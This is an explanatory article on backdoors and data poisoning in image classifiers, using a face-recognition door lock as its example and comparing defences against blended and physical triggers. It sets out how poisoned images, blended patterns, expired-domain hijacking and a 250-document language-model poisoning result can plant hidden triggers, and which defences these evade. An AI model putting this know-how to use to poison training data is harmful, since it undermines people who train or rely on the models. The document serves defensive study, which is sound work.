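# Defending deep learning against backdoors and poisoned training data, and how well the defences hold against blended and physical triggers

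## How poisoned training data puts a backdoor in a model

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker. The model otherwise works as its owner expects, so a backdoor can go unnoticed in a system that has passed its tests. The most studied way to plant one is data poisoning, in which the attacker slips altered examples into the training data. Researchers first described such attacks on deep neural networks in 2017 and published the first countermeasures a year later. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers test these defences in 183 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that images were the most common subject.

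### A door lock that recognises faces

Suppose a company replaces its badge readers with a camera. It collects photographs of its staff and labels each one with the person's name. It uses these to train a neural network, a program that takes in a photograph's pixel values and outputs a probability for each name. The door opens if the most probable name belongs to someone with access and its probability is high enough.

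A network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations. Defenders usually read them from the last hidden layer, just before the network converts them into probabilities. Training means searching for weights θ that make the outputs agree with the labels:

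θ* = arg min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its label, n the number of photographs, and L the loss, which measures how far the network's answer is from the label.

Any feature that helps predict the labels will lower the loss, whether it is the shape of a jaw or a smudge in the corner of the picture. Suppose someone on the data-collection team adds sixty photographs of strangers, lays the same faint pattern over each, and labels them all as the finance director. The strangers' faces have little in common, so the pattern is by far the easiest feature to connect with the label, and the model learns that association. Afterwards, anyone who presents the pattern to the camera gets the director's access. The pattern is the trigger, the signal that activates the backdoor. The director's name is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive.

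Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tracked how networks learn backdoors during training in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark that runs many attacks against many defences under the same conditions. When the trigger was a pattern mixed into the whole image, the loss on poisoned images usually fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and faster still with more poisoned images or a stronger pattern. Poisoned images all push the weights towards one class, while clean images push them towards many, and the weight updates from poisoned images were correspondingly more alike. The network learned a very small patch slowly, probably because the random crops and flips that are routine in training obscured it, but it did eventually learn the backdoor.

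### Measuring a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. A buyer would naturally check this figure, but a successful attack barely changes it. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

Papers differ on a detail of the second measure. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, count only images that do not already belong to the target class:

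attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t]

where f is the model, T adds the trigger to an image x, y is the image's true label and t is the target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey, leave the condition out. With ten equally common classes, an accurate model that has no backdoor at all would then score about 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class anyway. With a thousand people on the list the difference is negligible.

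A low attack success rate after a defence also does not mean that the model classifies triggered inputs correctly. A repaired lock might stop identifying a stranger as the finance director but identify them as the receptionist instead. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class.

### Wrong labels, right labels and two kinds of attacker

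Each of the sixty photographs in the door-lock example is labelled as the finance director but plainly shows somebody else. This is altered-label poisoning, which researchers call "dirty-label". The attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and gives them the target label. A reviewer who knows the director's face can spot the wrong name, however faint the trigger is.

In correct-label poisoning ("clean-label" in the literature), every poisoned image belongs to the class on its label. Turner and colleagues first added a trigger only to images of the target class, but this had little success: even at 25% poisoning, the attack passed 50% success for just one class. The model could already recognise those images from their content, so the trigger did little to help it classify them. They then made the poisoned images harder to classify while keeping them recognisable to a person. One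 method blended an image slightly towards another class with a generative model, a network that produces realistic images. The other added small pixel changes, computed on a separate network, that raise the loss. Both methods made the natural features less useful and the trigger an easier cue, so the attack succeeded.

Attackers also differ in how much of the process they control. A data-only attacker, like the insider at the lock company, contributes examples but has no control over the training run. An attacker who controls training can choose the settings, design the trigger and the weights together, or edit the finished weights directly, in which case the training data may hold no trace of the attack. Anyone who outsources training or downloads a ready-made model is exposed to this second kind of attacker. Either kind may mount an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the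 defence it will face.

### Opaque patches, blended patterns and worn objects

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced the small opaque patch as a backdoor trigger. Their attacker is a dishonest training provider who poisons the data by stamping the patch on some of the training images and changing their labels. On handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough. When the attack targeted one digit at a time, the network misread more than 99% of triggered digits as the attacker intended, while its error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network.

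The researchers then used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, with a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, as the trigger. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. The researchers also tested a physical trigger, meaning a real object in the scene, by sticking a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Part of the backdoor's effect survived when they retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs.

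Later studies use "BadNets" for patch attacks in general, usually assuming that the attacker can change only the training data. A common version puts a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in one corner of the image. On a 32×32 image, the pattern covers only 9 of 1,024 pixels, but it replaces them completely and anyone who looks closely can see it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the change over the whole picture instead. A blended trigger is a pattern k mixed into an image x at partial opacity:

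x' = αk + (1 − α)x

The blend ratio α is the pattern's share of each pixel, from 0 (absent) to 1 (pattern only). If a pixel has value 100, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the pattern has value 200 there, then at α = 0.1 the new value is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 100 = 110. At α = 0.02 it is 102, a change that no one would notice. The network has to detect a slight shift across thousands of pixels, so a defender who searches for a compact suspicious region won't find the trigger.

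Nobody can hold a translucent cartoon over an entire camera view, so Chen and colleagues also defined an accessory trigger, which changes only the pixels that an object such as a pair of glasses would cover:

x'ᵢⱼ = kᵢⱼ where the object covers pixel (i, j), and x'ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ everywhere else

A combined version applies the blend formula only to the pixels the accessory covers. Setting α = 1 makes the accessory opaque, while an object that covers the whole picture produces the ordinary blended trigger. An opaque accessory is mathematically similar to the BadNets patch, since both replace pixels in a limited region, but an accessory such as glasses looks normal on a face.

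### The 2017 face-recognition experiments

Chen and colleagues tested these triggers on frames from YouTube videos. After they dropped people with fewer than 100 images, about 600,000 images of 1,283 people remained. They made the poison from a separate portion of the images, so the simulated attacker saw none of the clean training data. The attacker also knew nothing about the model. The researchers trained DeepID, a nine-layer face-recognition network, from scratch and counted a prediction only if its probability exceeded 0.85. Without poison, the network reached 97.83% clean accuracy.

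Each poisoned image was a randomly chosen face with either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise blended into it, under the name of a randomly chosen target person. This is altered-label poisoning. Some of the results:

| Pattern | α in training | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Success at test α = 0.1 | Success at test α = 0.2 | Success at test α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 115 | 97.26% | 37.26% | 83.00% | – |
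| Cartoon | 0.02 | 577 | 97.13% | 92.96% | 99.89% | – |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 97.82% | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 577 | 97.73% | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |

In the first row, the attacker poisoned 115 images, about 0.02% of the data, with a cartoon at 2% opacity. The attack succeeded 83% of the time when the attacker used the pattern at 20% opacity, and clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. In the pixel example above, the pixel's value would have been 102 in training and 120 in the attack. The pattern can therefore be fainter in training, where a person may look through the images, than in use, where often nobody is looking. The network had learned a direction of change, and a larger change in that direction worked better. It always identified the pattern image on its own, with no face behind it, as the target person, but never did so with a different pattern.

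Wu and colleagues varied the blend ratios in training and in use separately, from 0.01 to 0.4, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They also found that a stronger pattern in use activated the backdoor more readily, once the strength passed a threshold (about 0.05 when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images). A defender who judges the danger by how visible the pattern is in the training set will underestimate it.

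The 2017 figure of 0.02% understates how concentrated the poison was. To balance the classes, the researchers drew 90 images per person in every pass through the data. A person in this dataset had about 470 images on average, so for a typical target the 115 poisoned images would make up about a fifth of the training images drawn under that name. Small differences between settings in the 2017 results probably mean little. With 115 poisoned images, a cartoon blended in at α = 0.02 during training did better than one at 0.05 (83% against 75%, at test α = 0.2), but with 230 images the order reversed.

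With digitally added glasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of around 90%. In the combined version, the glasses had 20% opacity in training and full opacity in use, and the success rate depended heavily on which glasses were used. Medium or large purple sunglasses passed 90% with 57 images. Large black-framed reading glasses reached only 7.25% with the same number, presumably because thin frames alter much less of the face, but 577 images brought every pair tested above 90%. Chen and colleagues also photographed people in real glasses and tried three simple defences, which did little to stop the attack.

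The face-recognition models in these experiments are long out of date, but Abad and colleagues found that BadNets and the blended trigger are still the two attacks that defence papers test most often. In the comparisons by Wu and colleagues, most defences removed BadNets easily, while the blended trigger survived most defences on all four datasets.

### Two meanings of "low ratio"

A "low-ratio" attack can mean one with a faint pattern (a low α) or one with few poisoned images (a low poisoning rate, the fraction of training examples that the attacker altered or added). The two are independent, so an attacker could put an obvious patch on ten images or a nearly invisible pattern on a tenth of the dataset. A low α makes the pattern hard for a person to see. A low poisoning rate leaves fewer altered images for any check to find and weakens statistical methods that need a group of them to stand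 out. The attack behind the 83% result had both a low α and a low poisoning rate.

Percentages also mislead when datasets differ in size. The face experiment's poisoning rate of 0.02% is below the entire range that Wu and colleagues test, which runs from 0.1% to 10%. But its 115 poisoned images are more than twice the 50 that make up 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Language models provide good evidence that the number of poisoned examples predicts an attack's success better than the percentage does. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using more text for larger models. At every size, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and 100 documents did not. For the largest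 model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Image classifiers may not follow the same rule, but a defender should not assume that a tiny percentage of a very large dataset is harmless.

Poisoning more of the training data can make an attack less effective. Wu and colleagues found that under several defences the attack success rate first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply, because heavy poisoning makes the difference between clean and poisoned images, or between clean and backdoored behaviour, easier for defences to exploit.

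### Where a defender can act

The defences a company can use depend on what it has access to. A company that photographs its own staff and trains the lock's model itself has access to the data, the training run, the weights and the camera feed. If it buys the lock instead, it may have the weights, or only the lock's outputs.

| Point in the pipeline | What the defender can do | What the defender needs |
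|---|---|---|
| Before training | Find and remove poisoned images | The dataset; often a trusted clean set |
| During training | Train so that the trigger does not take hold | The dataset and control of the training run |
| After training | Test the model for a backdoor, or remove one | The weights, for most methods; usually a trusted clean set |
| In use | Reject or correct triggered inputs | The incoming inputs and the ability to run the model; usually a trusted clean set |

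The boundaries between these stages are loose. Some methods clean a dataset by first training a model on it, then looking for poisoned images in the model's activations. They rely on latent separability, the assumption that the activations of poisoned and clean images in the same class form distinct groups. Abad and colleagues classify Spectral Signatures, an early method of this type, as an in-training defence, while Wu and colleagues list it as post-training. For a defender, a method's requirements matter more than the name of its stage. A buyer who has a model's weights but not its training data cannot use Spectral Signatures, but could still try trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that would act as a trigger.

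According to Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of published defences work after training and 33% during it, while few act before training. They think researchers have neglected the stages at which a defender could stop the backdoor from forming. Someone who downloads a finished model, however, can't intervene at those stages because training is already over.

The easiest requirement to overlook is the trusted clean set, a collection of examples that the defender is confident no attacker has touched. More than two thirds of the 32 defences in the table by Wu and colleagues need one. When they tested repair by fine-tuning (further training on clean examples), they used a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. For a dataset the size of the YouTube one, that would be 30,000 photographs. The lock company could take new pictures of its staff under supervision, at some cost, but a buyer who has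 only the finished model would have to find faces that resemble the original training data without having seen it.

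## Checking a dataset before any model is trained on it

A defender who has the training data can begin by checking where each file came from, whether it has changed since, how many images each label has, and whether any images look wrong. These checks are easy and don't require knowing the trigger. They can expose careless attacks, but most of them miss a faint blended trigger.

### Provenance and file integrity

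The door-lock company can record who took each photograph and when. People who train on web images usually can't, because publishers release many large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the pictures separately. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of consent in web-scraped datasets, describes this arrangement and notes that the owner of an address can later replace the picture.

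Some image datasets are distributed as lists of web links, so whoever owns a linked domain controls the images downloaded from it. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated what this would cost an attacker in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, or about 600 of its 100,000 face photographs. The attacker can't change the names listed with the photographs, but can serve any picture under them, including a stranger's face with a pattern laid over it. The researchers found no sign that anyone had done this.

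They propose publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. The hash is a short code computed from the exact bytes of the file, so a pattern at 2% opacity changes it as surely as a large patch does. Six of the ten datasets they studied adopted integrity checks after the researchers contacted the maintainers. FaceScrub supplied hashes, but nearly all third-party download tools ignored them.

Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. When Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M at its release with a copy downloaded nine months later, 183 million images had changed, and none of the changes they sampled appeared malicious. A strict hash check would have discarded nearly half the dataset. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can alter an image without changing its perceptual hash.

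A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher recorded. If the insider at the lock company adds sixty photographs before anyone computes the hashes, every hash will still match. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) warns that standard security practice does not cover attacks by insiders or by people who use false credentials to modify a dataset in a repository.

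Builders of web-scale datasets also filter what they collect. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) compares three such pipelines, including those for LAION and DINOv2. LAION's pipeline keeps a picture if CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, rates the match highly enough. The pipeline for DINOv2, an image model, starts from curated collections and retrieves web pictures that resemble them. Both select for quality. A caption filter might drop an image whose label was altered, but a faint pattern on a correctly captioned picture should hardly affect either filter. If the owner of an image's web address swaps the picture after the dataset is published, the new picture goes unfiltered unless the user runs the filter again.

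Gupta and Passerone propose running a separate poison detector before training. ImageBind, a pretrained model, converts each image into a list of features, which a conventional classifier uses to label the image as clean or poisoned. They tested the detector against three adversarial attacks, using 176,200 images. The classifier learns from examples of poisoned images, so the defender needs some that resemble the attack. To address this limitation, Gupta and Passerone propose adding detectors as new attacks appear.

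### Counting labels and inspecting images

Chen and colleagues found that counting the images under each label did not help detect poisoning in their face dataset, even though poisoned images all carry the target label, because the clean data already had far more images of some people than others. Adding 115 poisoned images to the average person's 470 would make 585, which is not unusual in that dataset.

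Counting works better if the defender knows what number to expect. If the lock company took forty photographs of each employee, a hundred of the finance director would be an obvious problem. But an attacker who can replace photographs doesn't have to add any, and poisoning existing images while keeping their correct labels leaves every count unchanged.

The next check is to have people look at the images. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *META-SIFT* with 48 experts from data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each 10% poisoned by a different attack, and had three experts per set judge whether each image was clean and matched its label. In ten altered-label backdoor attacks, one of which used blended noise, the experts missed 10.8% of the poisoned images on average. In the correct-label attacks, they missed more than 86%, barely better than guessing.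 The experts evidently noticed wrong labels much more than triggers.

The experts also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. At those rates, experts inspecting all of CIFAR-10 with 50 altered-label images in it would find about 45 of them and wrongly flag about 4,560 clean images.

Results for faces could be better or worse. A reviewer who doesn't know the people in the photographs can't tell that a name is wrong, but patterns may be easier to see in larger pictures. Chen and colleagues report that at a blend ratio of α = 0.2, their cartoon was plainly visible, like a watermark, while random noise was still hard to notice.

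### Why a blended image is not an outlier

Software can check a dataset for unusual images. Chen and colleagues averaged all the training images and removed the 5% furthest from that average. They tested this on two attacks, and it removed none of the poisoned images.

In one attack, which used no pattern, the attacker added five slightly noisy copies of a single face photograph under someone else's name. This was enough for a 100% success rate in all ten trials. A pixel filter cannot detect these copies because the photograph is ordinary and the filter ignores the label. The other attack used glasses at 20% opacity.

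They did not run the filter on patterns blended into the whole image, but a short calculation shows why it would struggle. Let m be the mean image, x the original photograph, k the pattern and x' the blend. Since x' = αk + (1 − α)x,

x' − m = α(k − m) + (1 − α)(x − m)

Write ‖v‖ for the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so

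‖x' − m‖ ≤ α‖k − m‖ + (1 − α)‖x − m‖

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two distances, so it can't exceed the larger of them. A blend can therefore cross the filter's cut-off only if the original photograph or the pattern itself lies beyond it. When α is low, even an extreme pattern adds little to the average.

Suppose the photograph is 40 units from the mean and the pattern is 60. At α = 0.2 the blend is at most 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44 units from the mean, and only if the photograph and the pattern differ from the mean in the same direction. If the two directions are unrelated (at right angles), the distance is √(12² + 32²), or about 34. In that case blending moves the photograph closer to the mean, so a filter that removes the most distant images would be more likely to keep it. The same argument applies to translucent glasses if the pattern is replaced by an image of the same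 face wearing fully opaque glasses.

Measuring each image's distance from its class mean doesn't reliably help either. Zeng and colleagues tested this on data where an attack had blended a pattern into some images and given them all one target label. They selected the images nearest their class mean as presumably clean. On CIFAR-10, the selection contained only 18% as many poisoned images as a random one would. The figure was 89% on PubFig, a set of celebrity faces, and 130% on one group of larger photographs, which is worse than choosing at random.

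### Starting from a clean face-recognition network

A defender might accept that some poisoned examples will go undetected and rely on a network already trained on clean images of faces. Chen and colleagues tested this with VGG-Face, a 38-layer network trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. They kept the first 37 layers fixed and trained only a new final layer on the poisoned dataset.

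For comparison, these are the results for DeepID, which they had trained entirely on poisoned data:

| Trigger | α in training / in use | DeepID: poisoned images and success | VGG-Face: poisoned images and success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.05 / 0.2 | 230: 95.70% | 1,154: 92.70% |
| Random noise | 0.2 / 0.5 | 115: 97.43% | 11: 99.86% |
| Medium purple sunglasses | 1 / 1 | 57: around 90% | 230: 93.13% |
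| Medium purple sunglasses | 0.2 / 1 | 57: above 90% | 1,154: 95.12% |

The clean layers made the attack considerably harder with the cartoon and sunglasses triggers. With the noise trigger, eleven poisoned images were enough, although DeepID might also have needed fewer than 115, the smallest number tested on it.

The researchers do not explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that the fixed layers were built to tell faces apart, so they may respond little to a faint cartoon, much as they respond little to a change in lighting. Strong noise is unlike anything in their training data and could push the activations of every image containing it in the same unusual direction, which a final layer would easily learn to associate with one name. The noise was also much stronger than the cartoon, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the kind of pattern.

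How well a clean pretrained model protects therefore depends on the trigger, which the attacker chooses. VGG-Face is public, so an attacker could test triggers on it beforehand. A downloaded model may also not be clean. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks on published pretrained encoders (networks that turn images into features) in which classifiers built on the encoders inherit the backdoor.

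### Meta-Sift: selecting a small trusted set

A defender who can't clean the whole dataset may still be able to find a small safe part of it to use as the trusted clean set that many later defences need. That set has to be very clean. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that learns to recognise poisoned images from a base of 100 supposedly clean ones. It caught 99.95% of BadNets images when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned.

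Their own method, Meta-Sift, starts from the observation that a model trained only on clean data should do badly on poisoned data. It looks for the division of the dataset that makes this failure as large as possible:

B* = arg max_B Σ L(z, θ(B)), summed over the images z outside B

Here B is the part used for training, θ(B) the weights that result, and L the loss. B must hold at least half the data, on the assumption that most images are clean. Trying every division is impossible, so Meta-Sift approximates the answer:

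1. Train a model on the whole dataset for one pass.
2. Make a second pass in small batches. A small extra network turns each image's loss into a score between 0 and 1. For each batch, make a trial update of the model, adjust the extra network so that images with a high loss score lower, and then update the model with the new scores as weights.
3. Repeat both passes with different random choices. The experiments used five repetitions.
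4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur every image, score it with all five pairs of networks, and average the scores. Keep the highest-scoring images in each class.

Against blended triggers, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images with no poisoned ones among them from CIFAR-10, traffic signs, PubFig and three ten-class portions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The attacker had poisoned a third of the target class or, in another version, a fifth of the whole dataset. The selection from CIFAR-10 was still clean when poison made up 9.1% of the target class. The researchers also used a selected set of handwritten digits to train a detector of backdoored models. For blended triggers, the detector scored 99.92 out of 100 at separating clean from backdoored models, where 50 is guessing. With a randomly selected set that included poison, it scored 49.83.

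These results are strong, but they aren't evidence about very faint patterns because Zeng and colleagues do not report the blend ratio. Such patterns might escape detection because step 1 trains on the poisoned images too, and Wu and colleagues found that networks usually learn whole-image patterns early. If the model has learned the trigger after one pass, the poisoned images will have a low loss and look clean. That evidently didn't happen in these tests, but it could with another pattern or training setup.

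Meta-Sift could reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, too little to train a good model on. It also failed once poison made up half of the target class, when its selection contained 46% as many blended images as a random selection. The selection stayed clean in adaptive tests that disguised the poison from three attacks with extra pixel changes. None of the three was a blended attack, and only BadNets still worked well once disguised.

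### Incompatibility clustering: removing data that does not help the rest

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, aim to clean the entire dataset. They assume that learning a trigger doesn't help a model recognise ordinary pictures, or vice versa.

To make this exact, let ε(S) be the average error on a set S of a model trained on a random part of S. Let ε(S|T) be the error on S when the random part comes from S and T together. T is incompatible with S if ε(S|T) ≥ ε(S), meaning that adding T brings no improvement. Jin and colleagues prove that if the clean and poisoned data are incompatible in this way, down to all their subsets, then the smallest subset with the lowest possible error is either all clean or all poisoned. Finding that subset exactly is impractical, so on CIFAR-10 they proceed as follows:

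1. Train a model briefly on a random quarter of the images in each class.
2. Measure its loss on every image and keep those with the lowest loss. Repeat, keeping fewer each time, until about 12% of the dataset remains. These images form one group.
3. Set the group aside and start again on the rest, until there are eight groups. Do all of this three times, which gives 24 groups.
4. Train a model on each group and let the 24 models vote on the class of every image. Keep an image if the most common answer matches its label, or if its loss is in the lower half for its class.
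5. Train a final model on the images that remain, and use it to recover clean images that the vote rejected.

The vote works because most of the data should be clean, so the clean groups should outnumber any poisoned groups that can vote for the attacker's label. The method requires a lot of extra training and also discards some clean images. In the tests with small patches, it wrongly removed around 3,800 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

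In 134 of 165 combinations of attack, classes and poisoning rate, the defence brought the attack's success below 1%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was about 91%, compared with 93% for a model trained on unpoisoned data. The only blended trigger in the main tests was an 8×8-pixel picture, such as a peace sign, placed in the top left corner at 80% opacity. Against this trigger, the defence succeeded in 22 of 24 cases on traffic signs but only 12 of 24 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded in six of eight cases when the attacker poisoned 5% of one class, but in only one of eight at 20%. Perhaps the larger amounts of poison ended up in more of the groups, whose models then voted to keep it. The trigger covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image, and at 80% opacity it is much closer to a BadNets patch than to a cartoon blended over a whole face at 2%.

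## Finding poisoned images from a model's internal activations

A pattern at 2% opacity hardly changes an image's pixels, but it has to affect a backdoored model's activations enough to change the model's answer. A defender who has the training data can look for this effect, usually by training a model on the suspect dataset, recording its activations for every training image, removing the images whose activations look abnormal, and training a new model on the rest. The defender needs enough computing power to train twice, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

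These methods work only if latent separability holds, meaning that the poisoned images under a label form a separate group in the model's activations. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on blended triggers, first with an ordinary attack and then with one designed to violate it.

### Why poisoned images separate from clean ones

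In the door-lock example, the final layer gives each name k a score, w_k · f(x). Here f(x) is the photograph's list of activations, w_k is a list of weights for that name, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Take one of the sixty poisoned photographs, showing a stranger who happens to look like the receptionist. As a simplification, split its activations into a part c that comes from the face and a part p that comes from the pattern. The model will choose the director (d) over the receptionist (r) only if

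(w_d − w_r) · p > (w_r − w_d) · c

If the face alone scores 9 for the receptionist and 2 for the director, the pattern has to add more than 7 points in the director's favour. It has to do this for all the strangers, including those whose faces score much higher for someone else, so training makes p large. Genuine photographs of the director contain no p, so the poisoned photographs are displaced from them, all in roughly the same direction.

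Qi and colleagues offer this explanation and a complementary one: recognising a pattern has little to do with recognising a face, so the model in effect learns two unrelated tasks and need not represent their images alike.

The silhouette score measures how well the two groups separate. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own group and b its average distance to the images in the other group. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over all images. It is near 1 for tight groups that lie far apart and near 0 for groups that overlap. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch scored 0.47 and a correct-label attack 0.40. The ordinary blended trigger scored 0.26, the lowest of the six existing attacks tested, including several newer and more elaborate ones.

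### Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures

The two oldest procedures, both from 2018, look for the second group directly. Activation Clustering works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset and record the last hidden layer's activations for every training image.
2. Take the images under one label and compress their activations to about ten numbers each.
3. Divide them into two groups with k-means. This algorithm assigns each image to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until nothing changes.
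4. Decide whether either group is poisoned. A group that is much smaller than the other, or a high silhouette score, counts as suspicious. A more expensive check is to train a model without the group and see whether it assigns those images to a different class.
5. Repeat for every label, remove the suspicious groups and retrain.

K-means always returns two groups, even if the images are not of two kinds. It splits the images to reduce their total squared distance from the centres of their groups, and if only a few images are poisoned, that split may not separate them from the clean ones.

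Suppose 3% of the images under the target label are poisoned, about the share that 150 images make up in one CIFAR-10 class, and the trigger moves their activations 10 units from the clean average. Separating them from the rest reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centre, which k-means tries to minimise, by 0.03 × 0.97 × 10², or 2.9. Now suppose the clean images vary in some unrelated direction with a variance of 9, perhaps because some aeroplanes were photographed in the sky and others on runways. If that variation is bell-shaped, cutting the class in half along that direction reduces the average by 5.7. K-means will therefore divide the aeroplanes by background and leave the poisoned images mixed in with one half.

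Spectral Signatures gives each image a score instead of forcing it into a group:

1. Train a model and record the activations, as before.
2. For one label, compute the average activations m and subtract them from every image's activations.
3. Find the direction v, of length 1, along which the results are most spread out. In linear algebra this is the top singular direction.
4. Score each image by its squared projection on that direction: τᵢ = ((f(xᵢ) − m) · v)².
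5. Remove the highest-scoring images, usually 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
6. Repeat for every label and retrain.

The method works very well if v is the trigger's direction. In the example, poisoned images lie 9.7 units from the average and score about 94, while a typical clean image scores about 1. But v is the direction with the greatest variance, which may not be the trigger's. If clean images have a variance of 1 along the trigger's direction, the poison raises it to 3.9, still well below the 9 along the aeroplanes' direction, so the method would remove unusual aeroplanes instead. In this example, the trigger's direction would have the greatest variance only once poison made up about 9% of the class.

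Spectral Signatures also removes a fixed number of images from every label, even when none are poisoned. When Qi and colleagues ran it on an unpoisoned dataset, it discarded 15% of the images.

### SCAn and SPECTRE: allowing for natural variation

Two procedures from 2021 try to avoid mistaking natural variation for poison. SCAn estimates what ordinary variation looks like and assumes that it is much the same in every class. In a face dataset, for instance, lighting and expression should affect everybody's photographs in similar ways. SCAn needs a trusted clean set:

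1. Train a model on the suspect data and record its activations.
2. Treat each image's activations as a class average plus an individual variation. Use the trusted images to estimate how the variations are distributed, with one covariance matrix for all classes. (A covariance matrix records how much the activations vary in each direction.)
3. For each label, fit the activations with a single average, then with two averages, using the same covariance matrix both times.
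4. Calculate how much more probable the data are under the fit with two averages.
5. Compare this figure across labels. If it is unusually high for one label, remove the group that appears to be poisoned, and retrain.

SPECTRE keeps the scoring idea from Spectral Signatures but first rescales the activations so that natural variation is equal in all directions:

1. Record the activations for one label and keep only the directions with the most variance, to make the next step manageable.
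2. Estimate the average and covariance of the clean images alone. The defender doesn't know which images those are, so SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which limit the influence of a minority of unusual points, much as a median does.
3. Rescale all the activations so that, by this estimate, clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction.
4. Compute the covariance matrix S of the rescaled activations, including the poisoned ones. Any direction whose variance is still well above 1 is suspicious.
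5. Score each image by hᵀ exp(c(S − I)) h. Here h is its rescaled activations (measured from the estimated clean average), I is the identity matrix, and c is a positive number that sets how strongly the score favours the suspicious directions. At c = 0 the score is just the squared distance from the average. At very high values it becomes the squared projection on the top direction, as in Spectral Signatures.
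6. Do this for every label, pick the label with the most abnormal scores, remove its highest-scoring images and retrain.

In the aeroplane example, rescaling reduces one direction's variance from 9 to 1 and leaves the trigger direction's variance at 3.9, so the trigger stands out. This requires step 2, because if SPECTRE rescaled by the ordinary covariance of all the images, including the poisoned ones, every direction would have a variance of exactly 1 and the trigger would not stand out.

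### The test on an ordinary blended trigger

Qi and colleagues tested all four procedures on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images (0.3% of the training data). The results are averages over three runs. Without a defence, an ordinary blended trigger succeeded 89.0% of the time.

| Procedure | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Success after retraining |
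|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 0% | 87.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8% | 4.4% | 58.6% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 87.8% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |

Activation Clustering and SCAn removed nothing, so evidently neither flagged the target class, and a defender using either one would have been told that a poisoned dataset was clean. But against the BadNets patch, each of the four procedures removed at least 98% of the poisoned images and the attack's success rate fell to 1.3% or less, so a test that used only patches would make all four look equally good.

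Spectral Signatures removed 53.8% of the 150 poisoned images, leaving about 69, while SPECTRE left only about five. In the same paper, 50 images were enough to plant the ordinary blended trigger with 69.7% success. A procedure would have to remove two thirds of the 150 just to get down to 50.

Using fewer poisoned images was not enough to defeat SPECTRE. When there were only 50, it removed 84% of them, leaving eight, and the attack's success rate fell to 8.7%. SPECTRE also found every poisoned image in a correct-label attack, a type that the human experts in the study by Zeng and colleagues mostly missed.

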